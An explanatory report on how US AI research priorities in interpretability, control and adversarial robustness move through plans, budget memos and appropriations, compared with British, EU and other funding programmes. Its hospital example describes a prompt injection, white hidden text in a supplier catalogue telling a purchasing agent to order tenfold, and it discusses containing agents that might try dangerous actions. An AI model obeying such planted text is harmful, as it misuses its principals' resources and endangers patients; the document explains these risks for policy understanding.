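# National AI research planning and the priorities of interpretability, control and robustness

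## What a national AI research plan is and which three priorities it names

A national AI research plan is a government's list of the AI research it wants to fund over the next several years. Many agencies fund research separately, and the plan gives them common priorities. In the United States, the White House writes the plan. In July 2025 the White House also published *America's AI Action Plan*, a much broader set of policies covering areas from data centres to exports. The Action Plan recommends a new programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". It also recommends making these three areas a priority in "the forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan". Roughly, interpretability is the study of why AI systems behave as they do, control is the means of keeping their behaviour in line with what people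 intend, and adversarial robustness is their ability to withstand attack.

The passage takes up only a few lines in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI policy. Engineers understand in outline how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) work, but they "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". That makes a system's behavior hard to predict, and the armed forces have trouble using an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. The White House therefore argues that the research would let the country use AI more fully in national security. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* added that such a tool is arguably hard to trust at lower stakes too. The passage ends by proposing a hackathon in which American academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses. It gives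 no budget or deadline and does not define interpretability, control or robustness. The White House also made a competing request, directly above the passage, for the same research plan to prioritize new paradigms that would make AI more capable, and it did not rank the two.

The national AI research plan is the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which is a separate document from the Action Plan. The Action Plan's stated objective is to "articulate policy recommendations", according to its introduction, which the think tank CNAS reprinted with staff comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). Breaking Defense pointed out that the Action Plan is not an executive order and directs nobody. Officials took public comments on the research plan from 29 April to 29 May 2025, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, a page from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing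 research. They meant the plan to map federal research over three to five years. The White House news page for its science office shows no such plan among the releases from late May to the end of October 2026.

### The bodies involved

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House's science office and leads the work on the strategic plan. It coordinates science policy between agencies and, according to NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), helps the Office of Management and Budget review the agencies' research budget requests. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of computer science in universities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk projects, which its programme managers choose and oversee. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of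 the standards institute NIST, tests AI models and works on how to measure them.

CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. President Trump has ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under Marine Corps guidance relayed by The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. The centre is one of the three bodies that the White House wanted to run the programme, but it is small. In November 2026 Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives,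 and reported that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research.

### Three questions about a hospital's orders

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as e-mail or a purchasing system, whereas a chatbot only answers. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies. The agent reads stock levels, ward requests and suppliers' catalogues, then places orders. One day it orders ten times the usual amount of a blood thinner.

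Why the agent placed that order is a question for interpretability, which DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, describes as the science of making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. The pharmacist could ask the agent, but a model can produce an explanation that reads well and has little to do with what caused the purchase, so evidence about causes is better. If the agent's stored notes include an old warning of a shortage, a researcher with access to the model's internal workings can look for the part of the computation that carries the warning's influence, suppress it and see whether the order shrinks. A hospital that rents the model from a company has no such access, but it can delete the note and rerun the same week several times. If the agent keeps ordering the tenfold amount, the note was probably not the cause. Both methods count as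 interpretability. For agents, DARPA phrases the question as "Why did the system take this sequence of actions?", and the last action alone may be a poor guide to the rest. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that an agent can book a flight correctly even though it made a serious mistake along the way.

Model control (US documents mostly write "AI control") covers whether the pharmacist can stop the agent. DARPA defines it as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". The hospital can apply some of these techniques in advance, by capping what the agent spends, restricting it to approved suppliers, or training it to stop and ask when a request looks odd. It can apply others while the agent is running, for instance by withdrawing its access to the purchasing system. Checking every step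 beforehand would make the agent too slow to be useful, so one idea in the guide is to sort actions by risk, with a signature required for opioids but not for bandages. Switching the agent off partway through a task can also cause problems. If it has cancelled the contract with the old supplier but not yet signed with the new one, the hospital is left without either.

DARPA defines control broadly, to include both trying to give a model the right goals and placing safeguards around a model that might have the wrong ones. Many researchers use "AI control" only for the safeguards.

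Can an outsider trick it? Perhaps a supplier has hidden a line of white text on the white page of a catalogue, where no human buyer will see it, with an instruction to order ten times as much. Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as intended while someone is deliberately attacking it. The word "adversarial" makes this a harder demand than ordinary reliability. A hospital can estimate reliability by counting errors on typical catalogues, but an attacker does not send typical catalogues. He tries one version after another until something works, so an agent that misreads one catalogue in a hundred thousand can still be an easy target. Nor does the problem end with the first successful attack, since the wards need bandages the next morning. Getting back to secure operation after a compromise is part of the robustness agenda in the second list of research challenges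 on the portal of GovSignals, where universities apply to the programme. (That list also adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which concerns whether people are still justified in trusting a system as conditions change.)

The tenfold order may well belong to all three areas. The hidden text got through because of poor robustness, finding it takes interpretability, and halting the delivery takes control. The boundaries between the areas therefore depend partly on how officials choose to classify research, and they have already done so in more than one way. In August 2026 OSTP published a national security technology strategy with 15 critical technology areas, including AI and autonomy. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) gave the strategy's full list of AI subfields, which has "interpretability and control" as a single entry and puts adversarial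 robustness with AI security in another. Any total for federal spending on "interpretability" will depend on such choices.

### From a priority to a laboratory

When a government announces that it is "investing" in one of these areas, it may be referring to a strategic plan, a budget request, an appropriation or a funded programme. Only a funded programme pays a researcher's salary. The following example, in which the priority and the sums are invented, shows how much the four differ. Suppose OSTP, with cases like the hospital's in mind, takes up "safe interruption", which is research on how to halt an AI agent partway through a job without leaving things worse than before.

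The strategic plan covers safe interruption in one sentence. That sentence shows agencies and universities what the White House would like to see over the next few years, but it provides no funding. In the August 2026 strategy, interpretability and robustness are two of 12 entries under AI, alongside swarm intelligence and autonomous command and control. The strategy notes that its subfields "are not meant to be comprehensive", and The Next Web reports that more detailed strategies for each technology are still to come. Being on such a list is useful, but it settles very little about funding.

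The budget request is the President's yearly proposal to Congress for what each agency should spend. Suppose NSF's officials read the strategic plan and ask for $40 million for safe interruption. The Office of Management and Budget weighs that against the government's other priorities and allows $30 million, which is still only a proposal. Real requests can also propose less money for a priority that the same government praises. In its request for fiscal year 2026, NSF put AI spending in its computing directorate at about $285 million, down from about $342 million in its plan for 2024, while the figure for biology rose from $20 million to $50 million.

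An appropriation is a law by which Congress gives an agency money to spend. Congress may grant all of the $30 million, part of it, or none. It may also give NSF one large sum for research without mentioning safe interruption, which leaves NSF's managers to decide how much to spend on it. A request of any size has no force until the law passes. For example, the Pentagon's latest request included $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure under national control, and The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Congress had not approved it.

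A funded programme exists once an agency has invited proposals, chosen among them and signed awards. NSF ends up with $20 million for safe interruption and divides it among twelve university teams, who hire students and start work perhaps two years after OSTP wrote the sentence. But if half the teams were already doing this research under another heading, the country has bought less new work than the programme's budget suggests.

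The steps need not come in this order. An agency with a broad appropriation can start a programme whenever its managers see a good reason, which may be just a line in another White House document. AI Forge is the joint DARPA and NSF programme for university research on the three areas. Its choice of areas comes directly from the Action Plan, and DARPA quotes the relevant sentence in a footnote to its guide.

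### What a plan can and cannot do

A plan has no money, so it influences research through people who have it, partly by signaling priorities. Soon after the White House released the Action Plan, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* promised a series of initiatives in line with it "over the coming weeks", including new AI research institutes. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because an agency does not design research institutes in a few weeks. NSF must have been preparing them already, and the Action Plan gave it an occasion to announce them and a label for them. A signal probably affects the next round of proposals more than the current one.

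Coordination is easier to see. The Action Plan named three agencies with different habits in one sentence, and in January 2026 they jointly held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA drew on the workshop for the programme's list of research challenges. Without a common text, each agency might have written its own list. NSF describes the aim as bringing government, universities and industry together around the same foundational research.

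Officials can also cite a plan when they ask for money, even before it is written. In the AI chapter of its 2026 budget request, NSF already referred to the public consultations on the Action Plan and the strategic plan. Citing a plan helps officials defend a budget line, but it does not oblige anyone to keep that line.

The record of the Action Plan's first year shows these limits. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of its recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public administrative output for seven, partly carried out 54, and was working on nine. The other 33 could not be verified from public sources. Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and worse on those that depended on construction, appropriations, long cooperation between agencies, or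 the agreement of companies and foreign governments. Research on the three priorities depends on most of these. The think tank advised Congress to provide lasting authority and money where the executive cannot, but a President's plan does not bind Congress to do so.

Companies are also free to decline, and this may be the tighter limit because they own most of the models that researchers would need to study. The White House's Action Plan left the decision on whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", according to the text preserved by AGORA. The federal testing centre works with developers through voluntary agreements, according to NIST. AI Forge is supposed to give university teams access to frontier models and frontier-scale computing power, but nothing in a research plan compels a company to provide either.

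## How the United States turns research priorities into budgets

In the United States, a research priority goes through nine steps before a laboratory receives money. Congress passes a law that gives agencies the job, the White House asks for public comments, officials from several agencies draft a strategic plan, and the White House publishes it. Every year the White House sends agencies a memo on research priorities. The agencies then request money, the President sends a budget to Congress, Congress appropriates the money, and an agency invites proposals. Different people decide at nearly every step, so a priority can succeed at one and be dropped at the next. Interpretability, control and robustness reached the memo in September 2025 but were missing from the next one, ten months later.

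### The law and the first three plans

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, gave federal agencies their roles in AI research. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a January hearing, describes what Congress asked of each agency. OSTP coordinates federal AI research. NSF funds AI research and education, and had to set up a task force on a shared national pool of data and computing power for researchers. NIST had to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Act also requires a committee of agencies to write a strategic plan for AI and update it at least every three years.

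Congress decides at this step, and a priority can fail here because an authorisation is easy to mistake for funding. An authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate a certain sum later, in a separate law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). The President then requested $14.9 billion less than that, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a July budget hearing.

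Officials have written three strategic plans, in 2016, 2019 and 2023, the first two before the Act. In all three, the fourth strategy is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The 2016 plan already included explainability, defence against attacks and long-term safety under that strategy, so much of what the White House now calls interpretability, control and robustness has been official policy for a decade under other names. The 2019 plan added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with companies. For the 2023 update, officials found the 2019 strategies broadly valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration, according to NITRD. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence R&D*, the progress report that followed in July 2024, covered federal AI research from 2020 to 2024.

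The plans changed mostly by growing. A university team could cite any of them to support work on explaining AI decisions, but so could a team in nearly any other branch of AI, because nine strategies cover most of the field. A programme manager with a fixed budget would therefore learn little from the list about what to cut.

### The plan that has not appeared

In April 2025 the new administration asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan. The stated aims were faster innovation, economic and national security, "human flourishing" and continued American dominance in AI. NITRD's summary of the request did not list safety or trustworthiness among them, though both had been prominent under the previous administration. The office published 332 responses, and officials said they would also consider the 10,068 responses to the Action Plan consultation. OSTP can use or ignore any of these responses.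 The comment period closed nearly eight weeks before the White House singled out interpretability, control and robustness in the Action Plan, so the public had no chance to comment on that choice.

OSTP, which leads the drafting, has about $8 million a year and 33 staff positions for all science policy, so it must rely on other agencies for much of the expertise and all the research money. An agency with no programme in an area has little reason to defend a sentence about it. Officials can also merge a priority with related ones or word it so broadly that existing projects already satisfy it, and outsiders will not see this happen.

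The White House also decides whether to publish the plan, and the plan can stall at this step. In January 2026 the House Science Committee still described the new research plan as an Action Plan recommendation. At the end of June 2026 the newest item on NITRD's list of AI documents was the page of public comments from a year earlier, and by the end of October the White House had still not announced a plan. By then the comment period had been closed for 17 months, and the three-year deadline for updating the May 2023 plan had passed. A release in November is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

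OSTP has yet to publish two separate AI plans. One is the research plan, which is supposed to guide AI research across the government. The other is supposed to explain how the United States can stay ahead of its competitors in national security. It belongs to a series of technology plans that OSTP promised in the August *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (White House, 2026), which Congress requires after each new National Security Strategy. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026), an August 2026 report in The Next Web, makes the two plans easy to confuse. Stan wrote that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, but she meant the second one. (The strategy's appendix has 14 critical technologies, not 15 as Stan counted.)

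While the research plan is missing, agencies have to work from other documents. The yearly memo is the most important of these for their budgets.

### Two memos, ten months apart

The directors of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sign the memo, which lists the research agencies should favour in their budget requests. It provides no funding, but OMB can later cut those requests, so agencies have good reason to take the memo seriously.

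In the memo *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) put critical and emerging technologies first among five budget priorities and AI first among those technologies. They asked for fundamental research with an emphasis on four areas: new AI architectures; techniques that need less data or perform better; "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems"; and adversarial robustness, together with resilience and security. Steerability means roughly how readily people can direct what a system does. They also asked for better ways to evaluate and measure AI. This is about as much support as researchers in a field can hope for from such a memo, and it came only two months after the Action Plan.

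An agency could still easily comply without funding the three areas, because Vought and Kratsios set no funding amounts and did not rank the four areas. In the same paragraph they asked for AI in fusion research, space analytics, drones and self-driving cars, and an agency could point to any of these instead. The memo, signed on 23 September 2025, may also have come late. In late September 2026, agencies were already developing their proposals for the following budget, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on appropriations. If the calendar was similar a year earlier, many agencies had begun writing before they received the memo.

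The next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), came earlier in the year, on 21 July 2026, and is very different. Its 14 pages do not mention interpretability, controllability, steerability or adversarial robustness. The word "control" appears, but mostly in reference to subjects such as light, quantum systems and spacecraft navigation. Its closest use to AI is in a passage on laboratories where AI systems would have "autonomous control of large-scale experiments". The memo also drops the earlier request for better evaluation of AI. Lack of space is an unlikely reason for these omissions, because the memo covers geodesy, ceramics and solid-state ionics.

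The main AI priority in the new memo is the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years by applying AI to science. The Department of Energy is building a platform that connects federal supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific datasets. Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to treat support for the mission as "a central R&D priority". Most of the AI projects they ask for apply AI to other fields. These projects include models trained on scientific data, automated laboratories, and collections of experimental records that researchers would otherwise abandon.

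They also say the Genesis Mission is meant to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". Taken literally, this describes the mission's design and does not forbid agencies to fund anything. But shortly afterwards they say that, because companies invest so much in AI, agencies should favour work that industry is unlikely to do on its own.

An OMB official could use that instruction against interpretability research, since the leading AI companies have their own interpretability teams and commercial reasons to defend their models from attack. An NSF official could reply that companies underinvest in findings that their rivals can also use, and that Kratsios and Vought give "pre-competitive research outputs" as an example of what agencies should fund. They do not specify which subfields they consider crowded, so either official could be right. NSF could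 quote the priority from the memo when it prepared its 2027 request, but for 2028 it has the harder job of arguing that the research deserves public money.

The omission does not show that the White House decided to drop the three areas. DARPA and NSF had announced AI Forge in June 2026, a month before the memo. In August, OSTP still listed all three areas in the White House's national security strategy, which it described as consistent with the July memo. The White House may consider the areas a defence matter, or may think that AI Forge already covers them. But the August strategy guides national security research, so an agency that funds civilian science will probably pay more attention to the budget memo.

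The memo contains no promise of extra money, even for the priorities that remain. Agencies are to raise the share of basic research in their portfolios "within budget guidance levels", so any increase for one subject has to come out of another. The only firm deadline was for agencies with at least $3 billion a year for research, which had 90 days to submit an action plan on funding methods such as longer grants and prizes. They did not have to report separately on whether they had followed the priorities by subject, and OMB will judge that when it reviews their ordinary budget submissions.

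### Why the Genesis Mission moved faster

The Genesis Mission shows that a priority needs leadership, facilities and money as well as a place in the memo. According to the House Science Committee, Darío Gil of the Department of Energy directs the mission, and the department already owns many of the supercomputers and laboratories involved. Money was also available when the President signed the order creating the mission. More than four months earlier, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, Congress had given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and its nuclear security arm $115 million for AI in national security.

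The department announced agreements with 24 outside organisations in December 2025, published 26 scientific challenges in February 2026 and asked for applications in March. In July the government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in federally backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

For interpretability, control and robustness, 11 months passed between the Action Plan and the announcement of AI Forge. This was partly because the White House assigned the three areas to three agencies at once, and the Action Plan gave none of those agencies a dedicated sum for the work. The nature of the research may also have played a part. The Department of Energy can start cleaning datasets as soon as it has staff and money, whereas an agency that wants to fund interpretability must first decide what would count as progress.

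### The request for fiscal 2027

An agency can drop a priority from its budget request to protect something else, or OMB can refuse it. The budget can also become so small that being a priority does not help much, which is the main danger for NSF.

The President sent his 2027 budget to Congress in April 2026. The figures below are from the House Science Committee, except for CAISI's 2026 budget, which follows from the committee's figures by subtraction.

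| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | $8,750.0 million | $3,963.2 million |
| NIST, total | $1,847.1 million | $853.9 million |
| AI measurement and standards at NIST | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| CAISI, the federal testing centre | about $11 million | $27 million |
| OSTP | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |

The budget request would cut NSF's budget by 54.7%. It includes $655.2 million for AI, one of NSF's official priorities. That is about a sixth of the requested total, but less than NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025. Funding for the other priority technologies (quantum science, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing) would also fall.

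NSF estimated that the share of proposals it funds would drop from 18% to 7% under the new budget. If interpretability proposals now succeed at about the average rate, they would then have to succeed at more than two and a half times the average rate to keep the same chance of an award. A sympathetic programme manager might achieve that for a few teams, but hardly for a whole field. Even in 2021, when NSF had more money, its director told Congress that it funded only half of the proposals that deserved support.

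The testing centre is an exception, as its budget would more than double and NIST would add 34 positions for AI. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would fund research on frontier models and the publication of evaluations of them, and is also meant to promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". Some of this work would help robustness, because tests can reveal how an attacker gets past a model's defences. But the new money is mainly for finding weaknesses rather than designing models without them.

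The sharp fall in NIST's total in the table is less severe than it looks. About two-thirds of it comes from one-off projects that Congress had added for 2026, and most of the rest comes from closing a programme that advises small manufacturers. No similar items account for the NSF cut.

### What Congress has done so far

For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed a similar cut, requesting about $3.9 billion for NSF, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. That is a good reason to doubt that Congress will pass the 2027 cut as written.

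By the end of November 2026, however, Congress had neither accepted nor rejected it. In September, Senate appropriators could not agree on total defence and non-defence spending, and Steptoe expected most of the work to wait until after the November elections. The fiscal year began on 1 October under a stopgap law. On 12 November the Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), which covers NSF, NIST and OSTP. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, describes the NSF money as a way to keep American researchers "the best in the world". That does not sound like a plan to halve the agency, but the bill is still a draft for the committee and its staff, and both chambers would have to pass it.

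The stopgap law expires on 11 December 2026. In *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the Stand Up for Science Foundation reported that funding levels were still under negotiation. The foundation, which campaigns against the cuts, warned that without stronger conditions in the bills, the administration could delay or redirect research money even after Congress had provided it.

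Under a stopgap law, agencies normally keep spending at about the previous year's rate but cannot start new programmes. This has kept the proposed cut from taking effect and lets existing grants in the three areas continue, but a new interpretability programme usually has to wait. The White House can ask Congress for exceptions. The headline items in its latest list were munitions, a battleship and the Golden Dome missile shield, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. DARPA is in the same position as NSF, because the defence bill that funds it is also unfinished.

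### No separate money from the other documents of 2026

The White House issued several other AI documents in 2026, but none could create a new research fund because only Congress can appropriate money. The executive order of 2 June 2026, which the White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists as "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", could at most direct how agencies use money they already have. The accord that President Trump signed with technology companies in September is voluntary and concerns how the companies police themselves, according to the Associated Press.

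The August strategy comes closer because its entries on the three areas come with an instruction that agencies should keep "a dedicated focus" on American leadership in the critical technologies as a whole, including AI. OSTP released the strategy on 17 August, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. OSTP also wants the government to carry more of the cost where security needs are critical and companies have little reason to invest, a position that advocates of public robustness research could cite. But OSTP commits no money in the strategy and leaves funding to later talks with Congress.

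New legislation has not yet filled the gap. The AI money in the July 2025 law is for scientific data and nuclear security. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved several bills that would write parts of the Action Plan into law or support them. Some could give an agency a lasting duty to do this research, which would remain even if the memo changed. The bills would still need to pass both chambers, and a different committee appropriates the money for programmes that the Science Committee authorises. The Science Committee's July 2026 survey of AI laws and initiatives lists no statute that sets money aside for interpretability, control or robustness.

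### Choosing who gets the money

The last step is the solicitation, which AI Forge reached while the research plan was still missing. Broad appropriations let agencies start such a programme, but they also let agencies move the money elsewhere when priorities change.

NSF relies on reviews by outside scientists, whereas DARPA leaves most choices to its programme managers. NSF's governing body, the National Science Board, approves the largest awards. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the board, and in early July every seat was still empty. An interpretability grant of ordinary size would not normally need the board's approval, but a large national centre might.

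Political appointees have also gained more say over grants. Under an executive order of August 2025, a senior appointee must review discretionary awards, so a proposal can now fail even if scientific reviewers support it. In the stopgap law, Congress temporarily blocked the administration from finalising new grant rules that would strengthen the appointees' role. In September 2026, reports said the President wanted a board of appointees with a direct role in grants at the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. Senior appropriators from both parties objected, and the White House dropped the plan within days, as Steptoe reported.

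## How other governments set and fund AI safety research

In July 2025, the same month the White House named interpretability, control and robustness as priorities, the British government opened a fund for research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. It had picked 60 projects by February 2026, four months before the announcement of AI Forge, the American programme on the three priorities. Britain was faster partly because it already had an institute of AI specialists who had their own budget and did not have to wait for a national plan.

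### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science ministry, DSIT. It tests companies' most advanced models, does its own research and gives grants. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The minister, Kyle (2025), told Parliament he had renamed it to reflect its focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

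DSIT plans to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million for 2025/26. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, half the planned budget for those four years. The money is meant for testing, research and technical standards, but the Treasury did not say how much each would get, so it may do little for outside researchers. The same Budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), which is closer to emergency response than to research on model control.

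The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses its own research priorities. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, it considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the risk much worse, and whether a government-backed organisation is the best one to work on a solution. The last criterion resembles the American instruction to favour work that industry is unlikely to do. AISI is better placed to apply it, because its staff test models before release and talk regularly to researchers at AI companies. But outsiders cannot fully check AISI's choices, because it keeps some of its methods and objectives secret.

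### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project. It started with just over £15 million and had £27 million by the time AISI announced the awards. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rate was at most 7.5%, close to the 7% that the US National Science Foundation expects under its proposed 2027 budget. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that researchers could also apply for a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

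The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed only one week between the deadline and the first results. AISI's staff then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. This help is valuable to an economist or a physicist who has never worked on AI safety, but it may also push proposals towards what AISI's staff already believe.

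The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two questions for applicants: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Together these cover most of what DARPA calls control. The agenda treats interpretability separately, and the institute's *Interpretability* begins with the problem of detecting when a model is lying. Robustness to attack is less prominent in the agenda.

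The funded projects are more varied than these questions suggest. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, including by controlling what a system remembers. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. These projects would be difficult to sort into interpretability, control and robustness.

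The fund's private backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Their support suggests that the companies regard at least some of the research as pre-competitive, meaning that rivals can all use it. But a researcher who wants to show that a company's safety methods do not work may hesitate to apply to a fund that the company supports. And if OpenAI would have spent the £5.6 million on similar research anyway, the fund has increased research spending by less than its full size.

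Independent experts are also scarce, because most people who know the field well enough to advise on it also have projects that need money. For example, the AI Security Institute lists Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, among the advisers who guide the fund's research focus, and LawZero, which he founded, received a grant. That is not evidence of favouritism, because advising on a fund's direction is different from judging proposals.

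When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said the next round would open that summer. By August, a notice on the fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although AISI expected to run other academic grants. The notice came too late to be of much use to teams that had spent the spring preparing applications. AISI still had a budget for the following years, so continued funding for an institute does not guarantee that its grant programmes will continue.

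### Smaller British grants

AISI's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists funding of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards research includes stopping attackers from getting past a model's protections, so this fund covers robustness more directly than the Alignment Project does.

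The AI Security Institute (AISI) states in *Grants* that applicants must propose research that would not happen without the money, a test known as additionality. Applicants have an obvious reason to say their research meets this test, and AISI can rarely find out what they would have done otherwise. AISI pays monthly in arrears after teams report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects public money, but a small non-profit, unlike a university, may not be able to pay salaries while it waits.

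The UK's AI Security Institute gave 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The UK government also put an initial £8.22 million into a Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together universities, intelligence agencies and companies, as Sims reported in Security Matters.

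All of this is small next to Britain's general spending on AI research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the government release *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The whole Alignment Project, including its private funding, is less than 2% of that.

### How ARIA changed its mind

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research in Britain and, like DARPA, gives its programme directors much of the choice over what to fund. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in settings such as power grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety. An AI system would propose an action along with evidence that the risk of harm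 stayed below an agreed limit, and a "gatekeeper" would allow only actions it could verify. Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would come to agree that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

The programme had three parts, which would build the mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them, and try out the results in real industries. Shortly before applications closed for the second phase of the training work, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled that the agency's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could stop it, but he agreed, as did the chief executive.

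Dalrymple's reason was that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that companies would soon produce most of the skills he had planned to pay for. This is an argument about additionality, like the White House's warning against crowding fields that already have plenty of private capital, but Dalrymple could apply it to a particular funding call, with specific evidence, and act at once. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the training work, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the tools.

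ARIA then also dropped a planned call for applications in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had rested on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which events had proved wrong. Ammann added in the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann had helped run the programme from the start and took over from Dalrymple, who became its technical adviser. Teams that already had contracts kept them, but those preparing applications for the cancelled calls could no longer submit them.

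The tools are for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise description of what it should do. Testing a firewall covers only some of the traffic that might reach it, while a proof can cover every case in the description. AI agents would do the laborious search for a proof, and a small trusted program would check it. People would still have to make sure that the description is right, because a firewall proven to meet it could still be vulnerable to a kind of attack they forgot to include.

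The new direction has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme. Teams of attackers tried for a long time to break into systems with formally verified software, including a manned helicopter, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Formal verification did not spread widely because the effort of writing proofs grew too fast with the size of the software, but AI may change that.

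But the programme now has less to do with making AI itself safe. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose subjects include the code on millions of Android devices as well as the containment of AI agents. Ammann says it is an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme therefore depends on alignment progress that other funders will mostly have to pay for, although ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers.

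### The European Union, China and Canada

The European Union funds research mainly through Horizon Europe, which has a budget of more than €90 billion for all fields from 2021 to 2027. The European Commission writes work programmes, usually for two years at a time, and consults a committee of member states. Outside experts then score proposals, which normally need partners in at least three countries. The 2023–2024 programme included a call on "Explainable and Robust AI", and the 2025 programme included one for methods to assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. These calls cover interpretability and robustness better than control.

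The Commission aims to sign grants within eight months of the application deadline. But officials settle the subject of a call well before it opens, so a team may start work two years after somebody first suggested the topic. In July 2025, the Commission proposed a €175 billion successor programme for 2028 to 2034. Even a much larger budget would not necessarily bring more AI safety research, because officials use the work programmes to decide how much of it to fund.

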